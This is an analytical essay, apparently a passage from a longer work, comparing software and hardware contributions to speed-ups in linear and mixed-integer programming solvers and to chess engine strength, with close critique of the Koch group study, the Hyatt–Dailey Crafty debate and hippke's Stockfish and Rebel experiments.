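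On MIPs, however, the new codes would probably have lost some of that advantage. They ran on the i7 once with one thread (a line of computation that can run on its own core) and once with eight, and the faster time counted. The old MIP codes could use only one thread. The factor of 50 therefore includes the new codes' ability to use several cores, which would not have helped on a single-core Pentium III. Part of the factor comes from the interaction between software and hardware, although Koch's group calls it a "pure algorithmic speed-up".

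The group multiplies the factors to get total speed-ups of about 180 for LPs and 1,000 for MIPs. The MIP figure assumes that a hardware factor measured on LPs also applies to MIPs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites the study and a more recent one for speed-ups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s. The average that Koch's group reports for MIPs is at the bottom of that range, and its average for LPs is below it.

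Individual speed-ups are less reliable than the averages, because listing the same constraints in a different order can lead a MIP solver to search a different tree, which changes its running time. The group shuffled each problem in ten random ways and measured how much the number of nodes varied. The average variability score was 0.138 for the old solvers and 0.070 for the new ones with one thread, so a single running time is less reliable for an old solver than for a new one. With eight threads, the new solvers' score rose to 0.114.

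### Where the gains came from

LP solving has advanced little in theory since 2001. The codes got better at simplifying problems before solving them and at skipping the zeros that make up most of a typical constraint table. Often a particular algorithm in a particular solver was no faster than before, but the best of the available algorithms was.

The larger change in LP solving was in the size of problems that could be solved, which grew as hardware and software improved together. The old codes could use at most 4 GB of memory. In 2008 researchers published an LP called zib03, with 29 million variables and nearly 20 million constraints, which no code could solve at the time. It required about 256 GB of memory. In 2009 Christian Bliek solved it in 139 days with a version of CPLEX that kept data on disk. Later codes took 16.5 hours on a machine with 88 cores and 2 TB of memory. Nobody has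 determined how much of this 200-fold speed-up came from the codes and how much from the bigger machine.

MIP codes improved mainly by searching fewer nodes. One way is to add cutting planes, extra constraints that rule out fractional solutions without losing any whole-number ones. In the lorry example, the weight limit is 2A + 3B ≤ 5, where A and B are the numbers of machines of each type. Since B can't be negative, 2A + 2B ≤ 5, and so A + B ≤ 2.5. But A + B must be a whole number, so it can be at most 2.

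Adding A + B ≤ 2 rules out the load of two and a half As. The best load with fractions allowed is now one machine of each type, worth 7. Because this load is in whole numbers, the solver finishes at the first node, without branching, whereas plain branch and bound had to split the problem twice. The old solvers finished only 2 of the 339 MIPs at the first node, and the new ones finished 25.

Other additions include methods for finding good solutions early, so that the solver can discard more branches, and methods for recognising interchangeable parts of a problem. Koch's group didn't try to measure how much each contributed. The vendors don't disclose everything they add, and the techniques depend on one another. For example, removing some variables can allow another technique to remove more, and if one technique is switched off, the others often make up for part of the loss.

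### The problems that the old codes never finished

The average speed-up on MIPs leaves out more than two-thirds of the test problems, because the old side didn't solve them. The group looked more closely at the 240 benchmark problems of MIPLIB 2017, a public library of MIPs. The old solvers all failed to solve the same 149 of them within 24 hours, even on the i7. The new side solved these 149 in a geometric mean of 104 seconds. It needed less than ten minutes for 123 and more than an hour for only two.

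The paper also gives the number of unsolved problems as 156 in one place, and Koch's slides repeat that figure. Both describe it as 62% of 240, but that is about 149, and 156 would be 65%. The paper's chart also lists 149 problems, so 156 is almost certainly a mistake.

Dividing 24 hours by 104 seconds gives a speed-up of about 830. Koch's group warns against using this figure because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken. The true factor is higher, but it might be 2,000 or many billions.

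The 62% also doesn't apply to MIPs in general. A problem could enter the benchmark set only if at least one modern solver had solved it within four hours and at least half of them had needed ten seconds or more. The first condition all but guaranteed that the new side would do well, and the second kept out many problems that were easy for everyone. The group also removed the few problems that the new side couldn't solve within six hours. Developers tune their codes on MIPLIB, which probably exaggerates progress too, as the group acknowledges. Five problems from the library's 2003 edition were still unsolved when the study appeared.

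Still, none of this explains away the old solvers' failures. The selection rules required only that a problem be manageable for modern solvers, and a problem that takes a modern solver two minutes could in principle have taken an old one two hours. The old solvers needed more than a day for most of the set.

### How the time limit determines the speed-up

Counting unfinished runs at the time limit would have combined the solved and unsolved problems in one average. Some testers also add a penalty, counting an unfinished run as 10 or 100 times the limit. Koch's group calculated the results these methods would have given for the MIPLIB 2017 set. The solvers are the same throughout the table.

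| How an unfinished run counts | 1-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| As the time limit | 37 | 335 |
| As 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| As 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

Suppose the new solver finishes a problem in 36 seconds and the old one never finishes. The speed-up is 100 with a time limit of one hour, 2,400 with a limit of 24 hours, and 240,000 if a hundredfold penalty is added to the 24-hour limit. The tester learns from the longer run only that the old solver also fails to finish within a day.

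If the old side fails on a share s of the problems, multiplying the penalty by 10 multiplies the geometric mean speed-up by 10ˢ, or about 4.6 when two-thirds are unsolved. The figures for the 24-hour limit rise by slightly more than this factor at each step.

Koch's group considers 37 a reasonable figure because it is close to the factor of 50 for problems that both sides solved, but the closeness is probably a coincidence, since a time limit longer than an hour would have given a higher number. It is more informative to report the 50-fold speed-up separately from the number of problems that only one side solved, as the group did.

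### Why a faster machine rescues so few problems

Only 14 problems took the old solvers more than 2 hours but less than 24. Raising the time limit from 2 hours to 24 is equivalent to using a computer 12 times as fast. On such a computer, the old solvers would have solved 14 more problems within 2 hours and left at least 149 unsolved.

This happens because the search tree can grow exponentially. In the worst case, each additional yes-or-no decision doubles the number of combinations to check. A computer 12 times as fast can then handle only three or four more decisions in the same time, since 2³ is 8 and 2⁴ is 16. Real problems often have thousands of decisions, and good codes skip most combinations in some problems and few in others. Running times therefore range from fractions of a second to longer than anyone could wait, and few fall between 2 and 24 hours. Knuth's plain backtracking SAT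 solver showed the same pattern.

When all problems are sorted from easiest to hardest and plotted by solving time, the curve stays low for a while and then rises steeply. According to Koch's group, running old codes on a new machine lowers the curve but hardly shifts the point where it starts to rise steeply. Shifting that point takes better algorithms. A typical MIP first becomes solvable through a new algorithm, then gets faster to solve through both software and hardware until it counts as easy, and after that gains mostly from hardware.

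Modern solvers also differ from one another far more than computers do. According to Koch's slides, an imaginary solver that always takes the best result for each MIPLIB 2017 problem solved more problems in 2 seconds than one that always takes the worst result did in 4 hours. Choosing the best solver for each problem rather than the worst therefore helped more than allowing 7,200 times as much time.

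Using far more hardware sometimes works. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how ParaSCIP used up to 80,000 cores to solve 14 previously unsolved MIPLIB problems. But this is rare, and recent hardware trends don't suit MIP codes especially well. Most mainstream commercial solvers still don't use graphics processors. Extra cores help mainly by examining many nodes at once, while better algorithms leave fewer nodes to examine. Thirteen of the problems that only the new solvers could solve took them more than half an hour, and on four of those, a run with one thread beat every run with eight.

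### Earlier comparisons of CPLEX versions

Earlier studies compared successive versions of CPLEX on the same hardware, and most were by people with a commercial interest in CPLEX. Bixby (2002), in *Solving Real-World Linear Programs*, found an average speed-up of 2.3 on 677 LPs between 1997 and 2001, but more than 20 on LPs with over 500,000 constraints. Bixby had created CPLEX and worked for ILOG, its owner at the time. Andrea Lodi of the University of Bologna compared the versions of 1991 and 2007 in a 2010 chapter and reported a speed-up of 67.9 on 1,734 MIPs. The old version solved 15.0% of a slightly larger set of 1,852 within 30,000 seconds, and the new one solved 67.1%. Achterberg and Wunderling (2013), both from IBM's CPLEX team, compared version 8.0, from 2002, with version 12.5, from 2012, in *Mixed Integer Programming*. They found a speed-up of 4.71 on 2,928 MIPs, and up to 78.6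 on those that were hard for version 8.0. Koch's study also has commercial ties, since Berthold works for FICO, the maker of Xpress.

The method of averaging can matter even more than the authors' interests. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, covered the same two CPLEX versions as Lodi, with the same limit of 30,000 seconds, and reported a speed-up of over 29,000. Bixby compared each of twelve versions with the next on 1,892 MIPs and multiplied the results. Each comparison left out the problems that neither version could solve.

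An example shows how this raises the total. Suppose the time limit is 1,000 seconds, and three successive versions take 100 seconds, 1 second and 1 second on problem A. On problem B, the first two versions fail and the third takes 10 seconds. Comparing the first version directly with the third gives a speed-up of 100 on each problem. In the step-by-step method, the first step leaves out B and gives 100. The second step gives 1 on A and 100 on B, for a geometric mean of 10. The product of the two steps is 1,000.

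This probably explains much of the gap between 67.9 and 29,000, though the two sets of problems may differ too. Lodi's figure is probably too low, because the old version reached the time limit on most problems. Bixby's figure doesn't describe the speed-up on any fixed set of problems. Large figures like these have spread anyway. In *MIPLIB 2010*, Koch, Achterberg and colleagues combined an algorithmic speed-up of 55,000 with the gains from hardware and wrote that MIP solving had become about 100 million times faster in 20 years. They used vendors' internal tests, and several of them worked for vendors. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) also points out that the head of Gurobi, who designed and analysed one such benchmark, had an incentive to show large gains.

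The older studies help to date the progress. The largest jump in Bixby's series, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when the CPLEX team built about 30 years of theory into a single release. The old solvers in the 2001–2020 comparison already benefited from that work, just as the old solvers in the SAT experiment already used clause learning. A time-leap experiment that started with codes from the early 1990s would surely have favoured software much more strongly.

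For LPs, the starting date could determine whether algorithms or computers improved more. By Bixby's figures, LP algorithms became 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, and computers 1,600 times faster. From 2001 to 2020, algorithms became 9 times faster and computers 20 times faster. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard LP algorithms had essentially not improved since 2004.

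## Why did early chess tests give opposite answers?

In 2010 two chess programmers drew opposite conclusions from the same test games. Robert Hyatt attributed two-thirds of the progress since 1995 to hardware, while Don Dailey attributed more than half to software. Most of the difference comes from whether one follows a single program through the years or compares the best programs of each year, and from how many Elo points one assigns to a doubling of speed. A short match in 2014 between a phone and a desktop computer favoured software.

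### The Crafty test

Hyatt compared two versions of his own program, Crafty 10.18 and Crafty 23.4. He dated 10.18 to 1995, although it played in a tournament in Jakarta in 1996. According to *old crafty vs new crafty on new hardware*, he got 10.18 running again by updating the commands it uses to communicate with a test program and fixing a bug that made it misread some starting positions. He didn't change how it searches or evaluates.

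Both versions ran on one core of a Xeon processor from 2006 and played the same opponents. The games began from 3,000 positions taken from grandmaster games, without opening books. The time control was apparently Hyatt's usual fast one, 10 seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move. He reported two runs for each setting in *Final results*, posted under the name bob, and nearly every run had 30,000 games.

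| Version and thinking time | Ratings in the two runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Crafty 23.4, full time | 2848 and 2851 | 66% |
| Crafty 10.18, full time | 2491 and 2490 | 22% |
| Crafty 10.18, half time | 2415 and 2413 | 15–16% |
| Crafty 10.18, quarter time | 2325 and 2325 | 10% |

The new version was about 360 Elo stronger on the same hardware. Both versions searched about 4 million nodes per second, so the advantage didn't come from speed. In one test position, the new version reached 19 plies in 9.6 seconds, and the old one reached 12 plies in 6.4 seconds. The new version skips far more moves and, unlike the old one, looks less deeply at moves that come late in its list of candidates.

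For hardware, Hyatt started from 20,000 nodes per second on a 90 MHz Pentium and 30 million on a six-core i7 of 2010. Six cores are less useful than one core that is six times as fast, because they partly duplicate each other's work. Hyatt's rule of thumb for n cores is

speed-up = 1 + 0.7 × (n − 1)

which gives 4.5 for six cores. Each core searches 5 million nodes per second, so all six are worth 22.5 million, or 1,125 times the speed of the Pentium. Hyatt rounded this down to 1,024, which is 2¹⁰, or ten doublings.

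Hyatt estimated the effect of doubling hardware speed by halving the old version's thinking time while its opponents kept theirs. Its rating fell by 76 Elo, then by another 88 when he halved the time again. Using a rough average of 80 Elo per doubling, he attributed 800 Elo to hardware and 360 to software, a ratio of about two to one.

Hyatt measured only two of the table's four cells, the old and new versions on new hardware, and extrapolated a third, the old version on old hardware. He had planned to slow both versions to the Pentium's speed, but decided that the rough estimate was close enough. If the new version also loses 80 Elo per halving of speed, it would be 440 Elo weaker on old hardware than the old version on new hardware, and hardware would easily win the time leap. Both men suspected that the new version's lead would shrink on slow machines, which would widen that gap.

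### Dailey's reply

Don Dailey, the author of the chess engine Komodo, is the "Don" who had been ready to bet on old programs and new computers in early 2009. By September 2010 he was arguing for software. Posting as Don, in *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more*, he took Hyatt's interim results, in which the old version had played only 1,327 games, and reasoned as follows:

1. The new Crafty was 377 Elo stronger than the old one.
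2. The leading engine of 2010 was Rybka 4, about 300 Elo stronger than Crafty. Software had therefore gained 677 Elo.
3. A doubling of speed is worth about 60 Elo. Gaining 677 Elo from hardware would take 677/60 = 11.3 doublings, which means a computer about 2,521 times as fast.
4. Hyatt's highest estimate of the hardware gain was 1,500 times, so software had contributed more.

With Hyatt's final figure of 360, the software gain is 660 Elo. At 60 Elo per doubling, hardware would need 11 doublings to match it, one more than Hyatt's ten, so software would win. At Hyatt's 80 Elo, hardware would need only 8.25 doublings and would win. The two sides are equal at 66 Elo per doubling, which is within the range of 60 to 70 that Hyatt had given as usual before he ran the test.

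Neither calculation rests entirely on measurements:

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Crafty's gain from software | 360 Elo | Measured in 120,000 games |
| Speed on the Pentium 90 | 20,000 nodes per second | Scaled down from 30,000 on a 133 MHz Pentium |
| Speed on one Xeon core | 4 million nodes per second | Measured |
| Speed on the six-core i7 | 30 million nodes per second | Perhaps only expected for the old version |
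| Value of six cores | 4.5 times one core | Rule of thumb from tests on single positions |
| First two halvings | 76 and 88 Elo | Measured |
| Other eight doublings | 80 Elo each | Extrapolated |
| Rybka's lead over Crafty | 300 Elo | Estimated from rating lists |
| Dailey's value for a doubling | 60 Elo | Rule of thumb |

The i7 figure is uncertain because Hyatt had earlier said he expected 30 million once he got the old version's parallel search to compile.

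The extrapolated doublings matter most. Hyatt stopped after two halvings because the old version was already losing badly, and going further would have required weaker opponents. Even the second halving is open to doubt. In *Deep Blue vs Rybka*, michiguel pointed out that the Elo scale may be inaccurate when a program scores only 10%. One percentage point corresponds to about 7 Elo near an even score, but more than 18 near 10%. Hyatt's published margins of error, about 5 Elo points, cover only chance variation and not inaccuracy in the scale.

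The fast games make the extrapolation harder to interpret. In a game of 60 moves, the old version had about a quarter of a second per move, enough to search roughly a million nodes. A Pentium 90 would have needed nearly a minute for the same search. The two halvings therefore measure the value of speed at roughly the search size a Pentium 90 could reach in slow games. Doubling the speed helps a program less when it already has more computing power, as later tests confirmed, so 80 Elo is probably too high for slow games on the i7 and too low for ten-second games on the Pentium.

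### One program or the best of each year?

Hyatt himself had at first planned to add 200 to 300 Elo for Rybka, but he changed his mind because nobody knew where Rybka's lead came from. It might have come from better ideas, better use of new hardware or an undiscovered flaw in Crafty. He wanted to run the same test on Rybka, but he didn't have its source code, and there was no 1995 version to compare it with.

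These are good reasons for not explaining Rybka's lead, but the lead is still relevant. A user called rbarreira reminded Hyatt that the original question was about chess strength in general, and Dirt had made a similar objection in 2009. Hyatt's result holds for Crafty, and he repeatedly said that it was limited to that program.

The size of the lead was also disputed. Hyatt couldn't test Rybka, but in his own tests Stockfish 1.8, another leading engine, was 206 Elo stronger than Crafty 23.4. He also picked out 6,000 games between just these two. Stockfish scored 78% in them, which he put at a lead of about 216 Elo in *Crafty vs Stockfish*. Dailey objected that a head-to-head result doesn't show how far Crafty was from the top.

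A user called Milos quoted four public rating lists, which had Stockfish 283 to 338 points ahead of Crafty. He blamed the difference from Hyatt's results on Hyatt's opponents, most of which came from two families of engines that Hyatt had used for years to tune Crafty. But the lists covered older versions of Crafty. In Hyatt's tests, version 23.4 was 10 Elo stronger than 23.3 and 81 stronger than 23.1. After adjusting for this, Stockfish was roughly 240 to 300 points ahead of 23.4 on most of the lists. Dailey's figure of 300 for Rybka is plausible, though perhaps a little high.

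Adding the full lead of 2010 also assumes that Crafty was as strong as the best programs in 1995. It was competitive. Hyatt recalled that two versions of Crafty took third and fourth place at Jakarta, and the ICGA's page *Crafty* lists a score of 7 out of 11 there, in a field of 27. But Uri Blass believed that a commercial program, Genius, was stronger on a single processor. He pointed out in the thread *harware vs software advances* (original spelling) that Genius had led the ratings of the SSDF, a Swedish group that tests chess programs. Any lead that Genius had over Crafty in 1995 has to be subtracted from the 300.

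### Which computers?

The argument about hardware began before the test. In early 2009, when the same people were planning a match, Dailey estimated that hardware had become 32 times faster in a decade and Blass estimated about 50 times, both far below Hyatt's figure of 200.

Dailey thought the Pentium was a poor choice of 1995 hardware, because workstations with the 64-bit Alpha processor were much faster. Dann Corbit recalled that none of his other machines came close to the Alpha's speed. Dailey remembered the Alpha as two or three times as fast as a Pentium, even allowing for its 64-bit design, and wanted to compare the best multiprocessor Alpha of 1995 with the i7.

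Hyatt answered that nearly everyone in computer chess had used Intel PCs in both years. If rare and expensive machines count, so does the Cray T932, on which his earlier program, Cray Blitz, searched 7 million nodes per second in 1994. Compared with that machine, computers were only about three times faster by 2010. Another user said the Cray cost $39 million, so the example mainly shows why the machines compared should have the same price. Dailey mentioned comparing them this way, but neither he nor Hyatt calculated the result.

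Dailey and Hyatt also argued about Crafty's design. Crafty stores the board in 64-bit numbers, with one bit for each square. A 32-bit Pentium often needs two instructions where a 64-bit processor needs one, so Crafty gains more from a 64-bit machine than a program designed for 32 bits does. In another part of *harware vs software advances*, Dailey proposed dividing the speed gain by 1.5 to correct for this. Hyatt replied that he had optimised Crafty for 32-bit machines and that it was as fast as its rivals on them, but neither he nor Dailey measured the effect.

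Dailey measured the speedup with Rebel, a commercial program of the 1990s that later played Stockfish in a time-leap match. The original program file ran 55 times as fast on his laptop as on a Pentium 90, and he scaled this up to 100 times for one core of a fast i7. Hyatt objected that an old program file can't use a modern chip's 64-bit instructions and extra registers (storage inside the processor). Hyatt's recompiled version of Crafty ran 200 times as fast on one Xeon core as on the Pentium.

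Dailey accepted part of this and guessed that a recompiled Rebel would be somewhere between 100 and 200 times as fast. He also quoted a benchmark that calculates digits of pi, which took 32 minutes on a Pentium 90 laptop and 12 seconds on an i7 laptop chip, a factor of 160. The two men's single-core estimates were therefore close, and most of the difference between Dailey's 100 and Hyatt's 1,024 came from the additional cores.

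Dailey wanted to settle the single-core comparison first and add the other cores afterwards. He noted that on the rating lists, Crafty gained only about 100 Elo from running on four cores instead of one. Hyatt's method treats four cores as 3.1 times as fast as one, which comes to about 130 Elo at 80 Elo per doubling of speed, so it probably overestimates the gain from extra cores.

Hyatt defended counting all six cores as a hardware gain because he had written parallel chess programs since the late 1970s. In a later part of *Deep Blue vs Rybka*, he stressed that he had used only the effective speed-up of 4.5, not the full six. But the 1995 version of Crafty fits this defence poorly, because Hyatt began work on its parallel search that year and didn't release a version with it until early 1997.

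### The split under each set of choices

The next table shows hardware's share of the total gain. "Crafty" stands for the 360 Elo between Hyatt's two versions, and "best" adds Dailey's 300 for Rybka, for a total of 660. The numbers 80 and 60 are Elo per doubling. The Alpha figures are based on an assumed speed of 2.5 times the Pentium's and on Hyatt's rule applied to four processors.

| Hardware comparison | Speed gain | Crafty, 80 | Crafty, 60 | Best, 80 | Best, 60 |
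|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 90 to six-core i7 | 1,024 | 69% | 63% | 55% | 48% |
| The same, corrected for 64-bit design | 683 | 68% | 61% | 53% | 46% |
| One Alpha to six-core i7 | 410 | 66% | 59% | 51% | 44% |
| Four Alphas to six-core i7 | 132 | 61% | 54% | 46% | 39% |
| Pentium 90 to one i7 core | 250 | 64% | 57% | 49% | 42% |
| The same, with Rebel's original file | 100 | 60% | 53% | 45% | 38% |

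Hardware is ahead in every row if Crafty alone represents software, even with Dailey's value for a doubling. It is ahead in only three of the twelve cases, all at 80 Elo, if the best program of each year is used instead. The choice of programs usually matters more than the arguments about Alphas and registers that filled much of the discussion. Using Hyatt's measured lead of 206 Elo for Stockfish instead of Dailey's 300 for Rybka would raise hardware's share in the first row from 55% to 59%, or from 48% to 51%.

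There is some reason to prefer the lower value for a doubling. By Hyatt's figures, Crafty on a Pentium was 1,160 Elo weaker than Crafty in 2010. A user called John Major asked how such a weak program could have beaten grandmasters online in 1995. Hyatt answered that these were blitz games, in which computers do better against humans. He conceded that the total was probably too large, but expected the hardware and software gains to shrink in proportion. This seems doubtful, because he had measured the software gain directly but extrapolated eight of the ten hardware doublings, so a correction would probably reduce the hardware gain more.

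### A phone against a desktop

Other early comparisons matched different programs on unequal machines. In *Hardware vs Software*, Blass quoted SSDF games from 2008 in which Rybka 3 ran on a single 1.2 GHz core and its opponents on four 2.4 GHz cores. Rybka beat Deep Shredder 11 20–19 and drew 20–20 with Zappa Mexico II. Both opponents were stronger than Fruit, the leading single-processor program of 2005, so Blass concluded that three years of software progress had been worth more than a tenfold gain in speed. Hyatt rejected the comparison because it used different programs.

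In September 2014, the chess software company ChessBase published a more extreme match in *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014). Albert Silver, an editor there, had heard two strong players argue that engines had improved over the previous ten years only because computers had become faster. To test this, he ran Komodo 8, a later version of Dailey's engine, on a 2013 LG smartphone, which took the place of an old computer. Its opponent was Deep Shredder 10, a leading engine of 2006, running on a quad-core i7 desktop.

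Silver estimated that the desktop was about 50 times as fast as the phone, based on how long Komodo took to search 20 plies from the starting position on each. In AdminX's thread *Komodo Android Experiment*, he gave the times as 580 seconds on the phone and 14 or 7 seconds on the desktop, so the factor could be anywhere from 41 to 83.

The engines played six games, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds per move. They started from three opening positions, and each engine played both sides of every position. Komodo won four games and drew two, for a score of 5–1.

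Silver entered the moves by hand and had to tell Komodo when to play, so he controlled its thinking time. He wrote that he might have extended the match if it had been closer, which makes a lopsided result more likely. ChessBase also had a commercial interest in the outcome. The article presents the match as proof that new versions are worth buying and ends with a link to Komodo 8 in the company's shop.

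Still, six games are enough to reject the claim Silver set out to test. If software had not improved at all, Shredder's 50-fold speed advantage would have made it about 340 Elo stronger than Komodo, at 60 Elo per doubling of speed. Komodo would then have had less than one chance in 300 of winning four or more games.

But the match can't show how much stronger Komodo was, or even firmly establish that it was stronger with this handicap. If the two engines were equal, Komodo would still win all four decisive games one time in 16. Silver's estimate of a 280-point lead comes from applying the Elo formula to Komodo's score of 5 points out of 6. If Komodo had lost one of the games it won, the formula would have given 120 points.

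The rating lists give a better estimate of the difference. Silver quoted single-core ratings of 3232 for Komodo 8 and 2770 for Deep Shredder 10, a gap of 462 points. Subtracting 340 for the desktop's speed leaves Komodo about 120 points ahead, which corresponds to an expected score of 4 out of 6.

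## How do 1990s and modern chess engines compare when the machines are exchanged?

A modern engine slowed to the speed of a mid-1990s home computer is clearly stronger than a 1990s engine on a modern processor. *Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the slowed modern engine. A year later, hippke tested the old engine on modern hardware, as Christiano had asked. The later work also attributed 23% of the progress over 25 years to hardware and 77% to software. That split is much less certain than this ranking, because it combines ratings from two lists with different scales.

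### A 2016 engine at 1990s speed

The new engine was Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, although hippke treats it as a 2020 engine. On a modern computer, it played 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against several older engines, which calibrated the ratings. To slow it down, hippke limited the number of nodes it could search, then converted each speed into MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and looked up when home computers had reached it.

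At full speed, Stockfish 8 was rated about 3400. At the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common home computer of 1997, it was still rated about 3000. Its rating fell to 2850, that of the world champion Garry Kasparov, at 68 MIPS, slightly below the 70 MIPS of a 100 MHz 486-DX4 from 1994. Kasparov lost in 1997 to IBM's Deep Blue, which had 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. By this estimate, an ordinary home computer could have played at his level three years earlier if someone had written the program. The "overhang" in the post's title refers to hardware being good enough before the software is.

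Some older methods suited old machines better than the newest ones. Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a large neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000.

### How the ladder of matches works

In July 2021 the same author, hippke, repeated the experiment and published the method in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The experiment started from Stockfish 8's rating of 3302 on CCRL, a public rating list, for play on a 2.4 GHz Athlon with 15 minutes for 40 moves. That is 22.5 seconds per move, or 17.5 million nodes at the Athlon's speed. A computer ten times as fast can do the same search in 2.24 seconds, so it needs about 90 seconds for 40 moves.

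Stockfish with 90 seconds then played Stockfish with 45 seconds. The copy with 45 seconds was 14 Elo weaker, so its rating was 3288. That copy then played one with half its time, and so on. Each rating is the previous one minus the Elo difference measured in a single match.

| Nodes per move | Loss at this step | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | | 3302 |
| 8,738,000 | 14 | 3288 |
| 4,369,000 | 20 | 3268 |
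| 2,185,000 | 28 | 3240 |
| 1,092,000 | 35 | 3205 |
| 546,000 | 108 | 3097 |
| 273,000 | 67 | 3030 |
| 137,000 | 53 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 175 | 2802 |
| 34,000 | 86 | 2716 |
| 17,000 | 277 | 2439 |
| 8,500 | 201 | 2238 |
| 4,300 | 335 | 1903 |

The ladder avoids matches in which one side loses every game. The price is that errors add up. If the matches have standard errors σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the rating after k steps has a standard error of

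√(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₖ²)

A match of 100 games, half of them drawn, has a standard error of about 25 Elo. The first result, a difference of 14 Elo over 100 games, therefore doesn't establish that the faster copy was stronger. The first six matches apparently had 100 games each and the last six 1,000, which cuts the error to around 10 points. After eight steps, the rating has a standard error of √(6 × 25² + 2 × 10²), or about 63 points. Halving the speed lowers the rating by roughly 100 points in that part of the table, so the error is equivalent to about two-thirds of a halving.

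Chance can't explain all of the unevenness, however, because the loss jumps from 53 points to 175 and then drops back to 86 in matches of 1,000 games. In hippke's similar test of Houdini 3, the losses changed smoothly, from 303 points at the slowest step to 79 at the fastest. Houdini also lost 713 points between about 4 million and 64,000 nodes per move, where Stockfish lost 466. The engines may really differ that much, but the Houdini test fixed the number of nodes, while the Stockfish ladder fixed the time. If the ladder used time limits at every step, Stockfish had only about half a millisecond per move at the last one, and tiny delays could have distorted the result.

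### 1994 or 1997?

The new version moved the year Stockfish 8 could have reached Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. The stated reason is that it used measured Stockfish speeds instead of MIPS. These included 6,200 nodes per second on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 and 127,000 on a 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999. PC engines actually reached this level around 2006, so Stockfish 8 was about ten years ahead.

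But the date of 1997 doesn't follow from these figures. In the table, 2850 corresponds to about 83,000 nodes per move. At 22.5 seconds per move, that requires about 3,700 nodes per second, and the 1995 Pentium was faster than this. The post seems to have treated nodes per move as nodes per second. It assumes 200,000 nodes per second for 2000 and 100 million for 2022, and extending a steady curve through those points backwards puts 83,000 nodes per second in 1997. Correctly converted, the new data support the original date of about 1994.

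A rougher estimate is less favourable to Stockfish. In the TalkChess thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* (2020), a user called Vinvin put Stockfish 11 at 2900 to 2950 on a 75 MHz Pentium. Version 11 was about 150 points stronger than version 8 on modern machines. If the gap was the same on the Pentium, Stockfish 8 would have been at about 2750 to 2800 there, slightly below Kasparov's level, compared with about 2980 on the ladder.

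The comparison with Kasparov is rough, and less reliable than comparisons between engines, because his rating came from games against people and CCRL ratings come from games between programs. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, the engine is so much stronger than any person that rating it on a human scale has become almost impossible.

### Rebel 6 on a modern server

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021) needed a strong old program that could play automated games. Both Christiano and hippke first thought of Fritz, a leading program of 1997, but versions before 2001 can't communicate with modern testing software. Stefan Pohl, who runs a rating list, suggested Rebel 6. An earlier version of Rebel had won a world computer championship in 1992, and Rebel's author, Ed Schröder, had adapted Rebel 6 to the modern communication standard.

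Rebel lost all 1,000 games in a first, overnight run. This gave no estimate of the gap in strength, so the next run was larger and used a rented server with a Xeon processor. Rebel 6 played Stockfish 13, from 2021, in 18 simultaneous series of games. Each engine had one core, 128 MB of memory, and 60 seconds for 40 moves plus 0.6 seconds per move. Neither engine used an opening book or endgame tables, and neither could compute during its opponent's turn.

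Rebel won none of the 1,911 games and drew 18, all as White. The reported gap was 941 Elo, give or take 63.

The Elo formula gives nearly the same figure. Eighteen draws are worth 9 points, so Rebel scored 9/1,911, or 0.47%. Solving the formula for the difference in ratings gives

400 × log₁₀(1,902/9) ≈ 930

The uncertainty is probably larger than 63 points. With so few draws, chance could easily have produced 11 or 28 of them, and the gap would then have been 1,016 or 853. A single extra draw changes the result by 9 points, compared with 0.2 in an even match of the same length. The conditions also seem to have mattered, because the first run produced no draws, whereas about nine would be expected at the second run's rate.

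### From 941 points to 23%

The split between hardware and software takes two more ratings. Stockfish 13 had 3630 on CCRL's list. Rebel 6 had 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, on the Swedish SSDF list of December 1996. hippke calculated as follows:

1. Rebel on the modern machine is 941 points below Stockfish 13, so its rating there is 3630 − 941 = 2689.
2. On the Pentium it had 2415, so the new hardware added 2689 − 2415 = 274 points.
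3. The whole distance from Rebel on the Pentium to Stockfish on a modern computer is 3630 − 2415 = 1,215 points.
4. Hardware's share is 274/1,215, or 23%. The other 941 points, 77%, are due to software.

The experiment measured only the 941 points. The 274 points attributed to hardware come from subtracting a rating on one list from a rating on another, so they include any mismatch between the lists. As the Stockfish FAQ explains, ratings from groups of players with different reference points can't be compared, because games determine only differences in rating.

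The two lists have no common reference point. The SSDF set the level of its ratings from several hundred games between computers and Swedish tournament players, and noted that American ratings were about 150 points higher than Swedish ones. It also adjusted that level several times. In 2000, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, it lowered all computers' ratings by 100 points because the top of the list was too high compared with humans. Rebel's 2415 rating predates that change.

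The games were different as well. The SSDF allows two hours for 40 moves, as the Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* page shows, or 180 seconds per move. The games on the Xeon allowed about 2.1 seconds. A Xeon core runs Stockfish about 200 times as fast as a 90 MHz Pentium would, but Rebel had 86 times less time to use it. It therefore did little more than twice as much computing per move as in its SSDF games, and the 274 points can't be the value of a 200-fold increase. (The post puts the searches on the Xeon at 17.5 million nodes per move. At 1.5 million nodes per second, 2.1 seconds is enough for only about 3 million.)

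The 274 points looked low to hippke for 200 times the computation. Diminishing returns were offered as the explanation, but they don't seem large enough. On the ladder, Stockfish 8 lost about 440 points when its computation was cut from 17.5 million nodes by the same factor of 200. Hyatt's old version of Crafty lost about 80 points per halving, which would come to more than 600 points for that factor. The next table shows how the split changes when one figure at a time is changed.

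| Change | Gain from hardware | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original calculation) | 274 | 23% |
| Stockfish 13 rated 3544, as in the original post | 188 | 17% |
| Gap of 1,016 points | 199 | 16% |
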